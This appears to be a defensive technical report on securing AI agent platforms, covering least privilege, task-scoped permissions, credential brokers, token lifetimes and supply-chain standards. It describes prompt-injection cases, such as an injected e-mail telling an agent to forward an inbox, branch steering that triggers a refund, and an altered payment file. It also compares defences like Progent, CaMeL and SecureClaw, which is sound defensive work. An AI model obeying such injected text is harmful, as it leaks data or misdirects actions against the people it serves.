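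Many systems restrict only which tools an agent may use. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool, where the model can fill in any recipient once the agent has permission to use the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a company can limit how much a tool returns to the model. For example, a shop's order lookup could report where a parcel is and leave out the payment details.

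### Access that nobody can list in advance

The mail agent is an easy case because almost every letter needs the same few steps. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older kind of token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A token that can only read that repository would be enough for this task, but the user may next ask for a code fix, which needs write access, and then for work on another repository.

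Sometimes even the user doesn't know what a task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the e-mail that it also has to read recent mail and post a summary on Slack. One of the recent e-mails contains an injected request to forward the inbox to a stranger. The real need for more access and the attack both reach the agent as text in an e-mail.

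Some argue that nobody can specify least privilege for an agent, because the rule requires knowing the job in advance. An open-ended agent discovers its job while doing it, partly from text that an attacker may have written. If a company fixes the agent's rights beforehand, it must either make them broad enough for every task, which leaves an attacker plenty to misuse, or accept that many tasks will fail. If the rights grow with the job, an attacker can influence how they grow.

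### How much unused access there is

The available figures suggest that people usually grant too many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that identities in several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Neither figure is about agents. The 1% figure also overstates the excess somewhat, since a permission that went unused during the study may still be needed once a year.

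*SkillScope* (2026) is more directly about agents. It tested agent skills, the instruction packages described earlier, and confirmed that 7,033 of 16,743 user tasks (42%) triggered over-privileged behaviour, mostly because of the skills' written instructions. The researchers constructed these tasks, so the 42% isn't a rate for everyday use. None of these figures compares what deployed agents are permitted to do with what they do. A cloud provider could make that comparison from its own logs.

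Managed services can also grant too many permissions by default, as AgentCore's default role did until AWS narrowed it in 2026.

Agents often pick a stronger tool than they need. In a test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases where a weaker tool would have worked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct this by instructing and training agents to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This should reduce accidents, but it is a poor barrier against prompt injection because the model still chooses the tool.

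### Granting rights task by task

A company can avoid some of this excess by granting permissions for each task instead of for each agent. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this is more practical for agents than it was for employees, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. Noyan's test used 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments, and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

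However, the small model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% includes those mistakes as access removed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, made the same mistake in only 11% of tasks but granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly refuse fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. None of the 12 settings Noyan reports for the two models met both conditions. The shop could still tolerate wrongly withheld permissions, since staff can answer letters that the agent can't.

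The method works only if the task description shows what the task requires. "Answer this letter" does, but "do what Alice's e-mail says" doesn't.

Asking a person to approve each extra permission avoids the guesswork, but people approve nearly everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been legitimate, but a user who almost always says yes will probably stop reading them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used a model to predict users' decisions, and the model's confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time. The same study found that users grant too much, so a system that copies their decisions would also grant too much.

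Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with few rights and borrow more by spending points from a budget that refills over time. Reading might take 1 point, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The number of points rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, seeing sensitive data and being able to send or change something. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the combination that the agent already has. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two, and the agent can't get the last one with any number of points.

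This rule would forbid the mail agent that sends its own replies, because that agent has all three, and the shop's staff would have to go back to sending the replies themselves. The proposal is untested, and the prices will change an agent's choices only if its model takes them into account.

### Progent

Progent uses a model to write an agent's rights for each task and asks for approval when those rights expand. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the details of a call, such as the recipient. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, blocks any call that no rule allows. The check is ordinary program logic, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get an exception.

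A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the set of calls *A* that the old rules allow with the set *A′* that the new rules would allow. If *A′* ⊆ *A*, the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, and Progent applies them automatically. Any other change needs approval.

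Suppose the rules for one letter let the shop's agent look up orders and write to the letter's sender. Once the agent has found the order number, Progent could immediately restrict lookups to that order. If an injected request to forward mail led the model to propose a rule with a new recipient, the solver would detect the expansion and hold the rule for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, office and chat tasks while some of the text they read contains injected instructions. With GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

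These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. With the initial rules and no updates, the AgentDojo figure was already 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer could realistically read them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules, and that Progent does nothing about attacks on the text an agent produces. Shi and colleagues accept both limits and add that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. A letter that persuades the shop's agent to promise a refund would get past it, because the agent is supposed to send replies.

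### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the steps of the task as a short program, which an interpreter runs. When a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

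The shop's program would fetch a letter, extract the order number, look up the order, draft a reply and send it to the letter's sender. An injected request to forward other letters can't add a step, because the program is already written when the quarantined model reads the letter. A stranger can still influence the values the program uses by quoting another customer's order number. But the order record would be labeled as readable only by that customer, so the policy would block sending it to the stranger.

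*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer screen, describes a remaining weakness called branch steering. If the shop's program contains a choice, such as offering a refund when a parcel is lost, a false letter can cause the program to offer the refund without changing any of its steps.

CaMeL's security measures keep it from completing many tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it finished 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in which CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. With the checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

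With the checks off, CaMeL still blocked all but one of 240 attacks. Two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack require a step that the planned program would never contain, so separating the two models is usually enough. On this benchmark, the checks stopped very few extra attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. But an attacker who knew the design would target the program's values instead of its steps, and the checks matter most there, so the benchmark probably understates how useful they are.

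*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. The rerun gives some reason to doubt this. A second model, MiMo-v2.5, also completed 18 of 48 runs with the checks on, and Garby and colleagues attribute the loss to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

Their successor system, Randori, recovers most of these tasks. Its model writes and corrects the program in a practice environment with artificial data, so nothing an attacker wrote can reach the planner through an error message. The model can also let the program accept a particular untrusted value, such as a payment request in a file that the user wants paid, but it has to decide this before any real outside text arrives. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that untrusted data can't influence a protected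 action except where the program accepts it in this way.

Randori completed 36 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Without the option to accept such values, Randori would have blocked these attacks, but it couldn't have done the user's task either, because no label can show whether a file the user chose to trust is trustworthy.

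CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole program before it starts, so a rule can cover the order of steps, such as requiring staff approval before a refund goes out. If some path through the program would break the rule, the checker shows that path to the planning model, which can revise the program before it has sent or changed anything. FIDES, a related design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data similarly and, with suitable policies, also stopped every AgentDojo attack.

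### SecureClaw and a direct comparison

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) moves the final check out of the agent's software. A trusted intermediary stores sensitive values and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary of each. When the agent proposes to send something, the intermediary writes out the full request, including the recipient, in a fixed form and uses a secret key to calculate a code from it. A policy program then approves that code. A separate executor, the only component that can send anything, recalculates the code from the request it receives. If the recipient has changed since the approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses the request. It also refuses approvals that have expired or already been used.

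Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw, Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small older model.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Tasks completed without an attack (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 297 | 68 |
| Progent | 24 | 337 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 356 | 59 |

Without an attack, an agent protected by Progent or SecureClaw completed nine fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, and one protected by CaMeL completed 39 fewer. Under attack, agents protected by Progent or SecureClaw completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, presumably because fewer injections diverted them from the user's task. Ma and Schmid had to adapt the rival systems to their own test, and using a small model probably hurt CaMeL, which needs a model that can write programs. But the pattern agrees with Garby and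 colleagues' rerun, so this test alone is unlikely to explain CaMeL's large drop in completed tasks.

SecureClaw's policy allowed all four of the attacks that got through. In three of them, the policy permitted the kind of action but didn't restrict it to the right person or context. The shop would make the same mistake if it let its agent reply to anyone who quotes an order number.

AgentDojo dates from 2024, before any of these defences existed, so its standard attacks don't target their weaknesses. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a determined attacker would succeed.

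### When an intruder controls the platform

These designs assume that the software doing the checking is intact. SecureClaw's guarantees are meant to hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent. But Ma and Schmid explain that a compromised intermediary can disclose the sensitive values, a compromised policy program can approve forbidden requests, and a compromised executor can carry out any action.

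An intruder faces fewer obstacles on most agent platforms. Someone who can run code in the server process of Langflow or n8n can skip any check that runs there. They can then do everything that all the stored credentials allow, in every workflow, however narrow the rules for each task were.

Limits that the issuer enforces still hold when an intruder controls the platform. The mail provider won't delete messages for a token that lacks permission to delete, and the gateway will stop accepting the shop's virtual key when its budget runs out, unless the intruder has taken over the gateway too. Suppose the customer database answers only requests that give an order number and the matching e-mail address, and answers at most 300 a day. The intruder would then need at least 167 days to copy all 50,000 records. If the platform enforced this rule instead of the database, the intruder could ignore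 it and copy the table in minutes.

Granting rights for each task helps less against this intruder, because the issuer normally relies on the platform's description of the task. The intruder can invent tasks, or wait for real ones and collect the rights granted for each.

A limit also fails if the credential it restricts can remove it. LiteLLM's approval rules failed this way in October 2026. The shop should therefore set the limits on its mailbox token and database account from an administrator's account whose password never reaches the platform.

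## Keeping long-lived credentials away from agents

Narrow limits reduce what a thief can do with the shop's mailbox token, but if the token is long-lived, the thief can use it until somebody cancels it. The shop can avoid this by never giving the agent the long-lived credential. Another program can hold the credential and complete the agent's requests, or the services the agent calls can accept short-lived proofs instead.

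Many platforms already add credentials only after the model has chosen an action, which keeps them out of the model's context. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires this so that injected text can't cause a model to disclose a secret. But an intruder who controls the server can still take any credential the server holds. The four designs below are meant to reduce what that intruder can take.

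### A virtual key from a gateway

An administrator creates a virtual key for the support team, limits it to $20 a day and enters it in the low-code builder. To get a draft reply, the builder sends the customer's letter to the gateway with this key. The gateway checks the key, the permitted models and the remaining budget, then forwards the letter to the provider with the real key and returns the draft.

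An intruder who copies the virtual key can spend $20 a day from any machine that can reach the gateway. Unless the administrator sets an expiry date, the virtual key is also a long-lived credential, but it is worth much less than the provider's key. The shop can also cancel it without interrupting other teams.

Because the gateway now holds the provider's key, Microsoft advises companies to guard gateways as the most sensitive class of secret store. It recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, so that nobody shares the administrator key. The gateway should require a login for both its web pages and its programming interface, and its management pages should not be open to the internet. It should run under its own account, with access only to the database objects it needs. If the gateway may have been compromised, the company should replace the credentials associated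 with it.

Microsoft also recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to model providers and other required services. In the LiteLLM intrusion it investigated, the attackers' program had three ways of sending out stolen keys, in case one failed. A strict list of allowed destinations would probably have stopped all three, though the attackers could still have used the provider's keys from the gateway.

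### A broker that adds the credential

A credential broker does for other services what the gateway does for models. Suppose the shop moves its mailbox token to a broker. The builder writes a request to send a reply and passes it to the broker without the token. The broker checks that the request is going to the mail provider and that the reply is addressed to the customer on the order. It then adds the token, sends the request and returns the result.

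An intruder in the builder can send whatever the broker approves, but only while they control the builder, and they can't take the token away. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, puts such a broker in a separate container beside each agent. The broker limits the destination, number and size of requests. It must check the destination because otherwise an intruder could have it send the token to their own server, as n8n's users could when some of its blocks ignored the list of permitted domains.

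A secret store on its own gives less protection. If the builder fetches the token from the store and adds it to the request itself, an intruder in the builder can fetch the token too.

A broker can add a token to a web request fairly easily, but the customer database requires a login and then a query. The broker would have to make the query itself, perhaps by offering a single action that takes an order number and returns one record. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) take this approach to web requests and remote server logins. Their broker gives the agent permission for narrowly defined actions and ties each permission to a session, so that a thief can't reuse a copy elsewhere. They have built a prototype but have only planned its evaluation. SecureClaw's separate executor follows a similar principle and has been tested on a benchmark.

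### A token obtained by exchange

If an agent uses an employee's own token, the service's log identifies only the employee. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of a prompt-injected agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m., which the log would show as a legitimate export by the employee. OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693 (January 2020), can produce a token that identifies both the employee and the agent. Its "sub" field identifies the person who delegated the access, and its "act" field identifies the agent.

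At the shop, the employee signs in to the company's login service, and the builder receives a token for that session. To look up an order, the builder sends this token to the login service with proof of its own identity and requests a token for the order system. The login service checks whether the agent may act for this employee in that system. If so, it issues a token that names the employee and the agent and lasts, say, 15 minutes. The order system can then record who delegated the lookup and which agent carried it out.

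This is awkward for an agent that works overnight, when no employee is signed in. The builder could keep a refresh token, but that is another long-lived credential. Otherwise the agent has to act under its own identity. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) makes this choice separately for each service that an agent on Google's cloud uses. The agent makes one kind of query with the employee's delegated authority and reads a database under its own identity. The application behind the agent sends e-mail after somebody approves it. If the shop handled e-mail this way, its agent would never need a token that can send it.

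Recording both names helps an investigator but doesn't stop the misuse. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains that OAuth confirms a token is valid and has the right permissions. OAuth can't detect whether a stranger's text led the agent to use those permissions.

### A cryptographic identity for the running program

The builder must still prove its identity to the login service. If it uses a password, the shop has only replaced one long-lived secret with another. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs ("workloads"), can remove the need for that password.

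The shop first registers the properties its mail agent should have, such as the machine and container it runs in. When the agent starts, a SPIFFE component checks these properties with the system running the agent. If they match, the component issues a short-lived certificate that contains the agent's identifier and is tied to a private key. The agent proves its identity by signing with that key, so nobody has to put a password in a settings file. The component renews the certificate before it expires.

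Version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault accepts these identities directly, according to *AI Identity*, so an agent can open the secret store without a stored password. Many outside services don't accept them, so Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging the identity for a token the service recognises.

SPIFFE can also be difficult to use on agent platforms because it identifies a running program, and a low-code builder may run everybody's workflows in one server process. The mail agent and a colleague's label-printing workflow would then have the same identity and access. To tell them apart, the shop would have to run the mail agent in its own process or container.

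The private key also protects against the use of copied tokens. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares an ordinary access token to cash, since anyone who holds it can generally use it. A service can instead require a signature from a key tied to the token, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. To prevent the key from being copied as well, *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware that never releases them. Even then, an intruder on the machine could use the hardware to sign requests.

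### What an intruder gets from each design

The table assumes the agent runs in a separate process from the platform's main server. If they share a process, an intruder in the agent gets everything in the platform column. The last column covers whichever component issues or adds the credentials.

| Design | From the agent | From the platform | From the broker or issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential stored in the platform | Any credential the workflow can read | Every stored credential | There is no broker |
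| Virtual key | One team's model budget, until the key expires or somebody cancels it | The virtual keys of all its workflows | The gateway's provider keys and administrator key |
| Broker that adds the credential | Approved requests, while the intruder stays in control | Approved requests for every workflow | All the long-lived credentials the broker holds |
| Token exchange | A token for one service, until it expires | New tokens for every employee and agent the platform serves | The power to issue tokens in anyone's name |
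| SPIFFE identity | One agent's identity, until its certificate expires | The identities of all the agents it runs | The power to issue any program's identity |

Virtual keys and brokers protect a long-lived credential by moving it away from the agent. Token exchange and SPIFFE may eliminate the long-lived credential for each service, but the issuer has a signing key that is more valuable than any one of those credentials would be.

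### From 90 days to 15 minutes

Suppose the shop replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment. If nobody notices, the thief can use it for 45 days on average and 90 at most. With a token that lasts 15 minutes, the average falls to seven and a half minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter.

Short-lived tokens help when the thief has only a copy. LiteLLM's leaked administrator key still worked 136 days after it appeared on GitHub, whereas a 15-minute token would have expired before most people could find it. Wiz found that the attacker behind LiteLLM's second poisoned release, version 1.107.0 in October 2026, was trying stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. Any 15-minute token that the malware copied in the first four hours would have expired by then.

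However, that malware also installed a backdoor. An intruder who controls the program can request a new token whenever the old one expires, just as the program does. If tokens last 15 minutes, an intruder who stays for 20 days can collect 1,920 of them and keep access for up to 15 minutes after the stay ends. Cutting the token's life to five minutes would shorten the total access by at most ten minutes.

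Short-lived tokens still make the clean-up easier. Once the shop has removed the intruder, the last token expires within 15 minutes, even if nobody knows that the intruder copied it. But if the intruder also copied the secret that the builder uses to request tokens, such as a refresh token or a password for the login service, they can keep requesting new ones from another machine. The 15-minute limit therefore helps little unless the shop also protects that secret, for instance with a hardware key or a broker.

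### Standards in late 2026

OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE are established, but standards bodies are still working out how to apply them to AI agents. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing protocols, without adding a new one, into what it calls an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It gives each agent exactly one identifier and calls fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. The group is still working on that version, so it may change.

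Two of the other proposals are unrelated but share the name AAuth, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Dick Hardt's version is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, two working groups and a new session on delegation and traceability discussed how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what such identification means for the people behind the agents. This concern applies to token exchange, because anyone who reads a log linking each action to an agent and an employee also learns more about the employee.

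The OpenID Foundation has so far contributed more analysis than rules. In October 2025, its AI identity group published a white paper that, according to Darinor, recommends that agents act with delegated authority rather than impersonate users. The foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the group's March submission to NIST, the US standards agency.

NIST is still deciding what to produce. In February its cybersecurity centre published NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper with basic open questions, such as how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent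 Identity and Authorization*, is more cautious and leaves open whether a demonstration is the best approach. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.)

NIST has gone further on tokens in general. On 15 September it finalised guidelines for protecting them from misuse (NIST, 2026). Companies can start before there is an agent standard. NIST's August post *Back to the Future* argues that they can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens that work only at the intended service. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a summary by the access-control vendor Permit.io, the US National Security Agency similarly recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and replacing long-lived secrets with short-lived credentials.

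### What platforms offer by default

Low-code builders still usually store encrypted long-lived credentials in their own databases. Managed cloud services such as AgentCore improve on this by giving programs temporary credentials for a role, although AgentCore's old default role made those credentials far too broad.

Suppliers of identity and security software are adding the missing parts. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reported in November that FusionAuth, which makes login software, had added token exchange for agents in version 1.70. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. A company has to choose and set up these products, and they don't change an existing workflow that has a fixed key in it.

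Employees can also undo a good design by giving an agent their password. NIST warns that agents can prompt them for it through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets software request information from the user during a task. The protocol's rules advise against using elicitation for sensitive information, but an employee who wants the task finished may still enter the password if prompted.

### A broker is also a concentrated point

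A broker that holds the shop's mailbox token, database password and other keys is an attractive target. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) makes this objection to gateways, noting that each is one more piece of software with its own suppliers and "concentrates exactly the traffic an attacker wants". Companies installed LiteLLM, for example, partly to keep provider keys out of their applications, and attackers then poisoned its releases and stole the keys from it.

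The broker is less useful the more easily an intruder can get to it from the platform. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a break-in at the platform, *r* the yearly chance of a direct break-in at the broker, and *s* the chance that an intruder in the platform can take over the broker. The yearly chance of losing all the stored keys is *q* without the broker and roughly *r* + *qs* with it, so the broker lowers that chance only if *r* is less than *q*(1 − *s*).

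Suppose *q* is 2%, *r* is 0.2% and *s* is 10%. The chance that the keys are stolen falls from 2% to about 0.4%. But the chance that they can be misused rises slightly, from 2% to about 2.2%, because an intruder in either program can make requests. If every intruder in the platform could also take over the broker, the chance of theft would also be about 2.2%, and the shop would have been safer without the broker. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for brokers.

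A small broker that runs no user code probably has a low *r*. It has no sandbox to escape, and if it accepts only a few fixed kinds of request, there are fewer places for a mistake. It also doesn't need a model to interpret messages from strangers, or a public internet address. This argument doesn't apply to a gateway with as many functions as LiteLLM, which had a web interface, could start other programs and depended on many outside packages. Each of these features contributed to a flaw or a theft.

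A low *s* requires separating the broker from the platform. The Kestra intruders could read the settings of neighbouring containers, so they would have found a broker's keys there if it kept them in environment variables. The shop should run the broker under an account that the platform can't control, preferably on another machine, and keep the broker's administrator password off the platform. The broker must also enforce its own rules, because if it approves every request, an intruder can use the keys through it without stealing them.

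The broker increases concentration if the company uses it to merge the credentials of five platforms that were previously separate, but not if it only takes over the credentials of one platform, which were already together. A company can avoid the increase by running several brokers and giving each only the credentials needed by the agents it serves, though it then has more programs to maintain.

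Some agents can't use the company's broker. The Hacker News cites agents that run inside Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365, whose requests never pass through a gateway the customer owns. The vendor controls those agents' credentials, and the customer can only limit the access it grants and ask how the vendor protects that access.

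## Whether supply-chain standards and laws cover agent platforms

When a customer asks how a vendor protects its access, the vendor may answer with the name of a standard or a law. That answer is useful to the shop only if the standard or law covers the credentials the shop is worried about, which are the mailbox token, the database password and the gateway's keys. To judge this, the shop can check whether the framework applies to the tool at all; whether it addresses the credentials the tool holds; whether it governs behaviour at run time, while agents are reading strangers' mail; and whether anyone has to comply with it.

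Most supply-chain frameworks apply to agent platforms because these platforms are software. But the frameworks are mostly designed to address whether the program a customer installs is the one its developer intended to ship, and whether it contains known flaws.

### SLSA and LiteLLM's two malicious releases

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, that covers how a developer made a release. It centers on provenance, a record from the build service that identifies the source code, the build instructions and the service itself. Build level 1 requires this record to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. At level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps. Version 1.2, published in November 2025,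 added separate levels for source code, the highest of which requires two people to review every change.

A customer uses provenance by comparing it with what they expect. If LiteLLM had been publishing provenance, any customer who required it would have refused both malicious versions of the March release. Those versions appeared on PyPI after "an API token exposure" (PyPI, 2026), so LiteLLM's build service never made them and could not have issued provenance for them.

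Dholakia and Jaffer describe LiteLLM's new release process as having isolated build environments and stricter checks. Such improvements can raise a project's SLSA level, but in October the attacker took over the new process.

Provenance would have helped much less in that case. According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker made LiteLLM's release project fetch the package from a malicious repository. A provenance record would have correctly identified the release project and the build service. Even at level 3, a build service doesn't have to list everything that a build fetches, so the malicious repository might not have appeared in the record.

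The source levels address what went wrong more directly. If LiteLLM had been certifying its release project at the highest source level, the certificate should have lapsed when the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule, and a customer who required the certificate could have rejected the release. This would work only if the certificate came from a system that the owner's token couldn't control. The attacker also held three people's tokens, and a rule that requires two people doesn't detect when someone is using a colleague's token.

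SLSA doesn't assess code quality. Langflow could have built every vulnerable version at SLSA level 3, and the provenance would have correctly traced the vulnerable code to Langflow.

### NIST's rules for developers

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers more of the developer's work. Version 1.1, from February 2022, has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. A 2024 companion document adapts the framework to generative AI, but it concentrates on how developers build and train models, and agent platforms usually call models that someone else developed.

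Two of the older, general practices fit the agent-platform cases well. The first, from the SSDF, is to give people, tools and services only the access to code that they need. LiteLLM did not follow it when it gave its experimental agent tool a token with full control of the company's GitHub organisation. If it had, the leaked administrator key would still have let the attacker into the tool, but the token there could have done little more than propose changes.

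The SSDF also tells developers to find the root cause of each flaw and search the rest of the program for others of the same kind. Langflow's 2026 flaw in public workflows is a good example of what such a search is meant to find, because it let a stranger's code reach the same kind of instruction as the 2025 flaw did. A search in April 2025 for every route to that kind of instruction would have had a good chance of finding the 2026 flaw.

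Customers can't easily tell whether a developer follows these practices, because the SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the methods open. The framework also mainly covers the developer's own credentials. Developers are supposed to ship secure default settings, which would help with Langflow's loose cross-site rules, but the SSDF doesn't cover which mailbox permissions the shop should give its builder.

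### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. The US government's 2021 minimum version has seven fields, including each component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have AI extensions that can record the models in a product and the data used to train them.

An SBOM is helpful after a poisoned release because LiteLLM is often installed as a component of other software. A company with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for version 1.107.0 in a few minutes, while one without them had to inspect each machine. But an SBOM has to describe what is installed now. A vendor's SBOM from September would not show that a server had fetched a newer LiteLLM image when it restarted in October.

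If the shop's employee replaces the builder's virtual key with the gateway's administrator key, the builder's blast radius grows to include the whole gateway. But the builder still has the same components and versions, so its SBOM doesn't change. Its SLSA provenance doesn't change either.

CycloneDX can list the outside services that a program calls and whether they require a login. Since version 1.6, it can also list passwords and tokens among a program's cryptographic assets, with standard fields for a token's state and expiry date. It has no standard field for what a token allows, so the list could show that the builder holds a mailbox token but not whether the token can delete mail. A company could add that in its own note, but other companies' tools wouldn't be able to interpret it.

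The AI extensions would not have helped with the main flaws in Langflow, n8n and LiteLLM. They record details such as a model's name and training data, and none of those flaws depended on which model the platform used.

### Guidance written for agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is written for situations like the shop's. Its ten categories of risk include text that redirects an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution. OWASP recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege by also limiting an agent's autonomy to what its task requires. In principle, this addresses both the credentials and the run-time behaviour.

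The Top 10 is voluntary, and compliance would be hard to check because it lists risks and advice but has no levels or pass marks. A vendor that claims to follow it may have redesigned its product, or may only have had a few engineers read the document.

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and US federal agencies must select controls from it for their own systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays that would adapt the catalogue to AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents.

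An agency can act before an overlay is finished, because the catalogue already contains controls on least privilege, outgoing connections, and protecting and replacing "authenticators", NIST's word for passwords, keys and similar secrets. An agency that installs n8n should therefore know which accounts n8n can reach and how it would replace their credentials. An overlay could settle points the catalogue leaves vague, such as whether an agent acting for an employee should have the employee's rights or its own.

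### KEV deadlines and the first attacks

CISA started the KEV catalogue in 2021 together with a directive, BOD 22-01, that gave federal civilian agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

CISA has added flaws in agent platforms to the catalogue several times. The table leaves out one Langflow entry, the cross-site flaw CVE-2025-34291, which CISA added in May 2026.

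| Flaw | First known attack | Added to KEV | Deadline for agencies | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Before the listing | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 21 |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | January 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 14 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 18 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 14 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Before the listing | 9 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 | 13 |
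| Langflow, a later code-injection flaw | Before the listing | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 |

CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation, so a listing always comes after the first attack. It listed the Langflow flaw of March 2026 a week after the first attack on Sysdig's decoy, and the deadline came three weeks after that attack. The attack came about 37 hours before the flaw's public CVE record, which GCVE (2026), a European database of software flaws, dates to 20 March. An operator who relied on new CVE records would therefore have learned of the flaw after attacks had begun.

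The deadline for federal agencies was also no faster than ordinary practice. Sysdig reports that operators take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. At that pace, an operator who started on the day of the advisory would have finished around 6 April, two days before the deadline.

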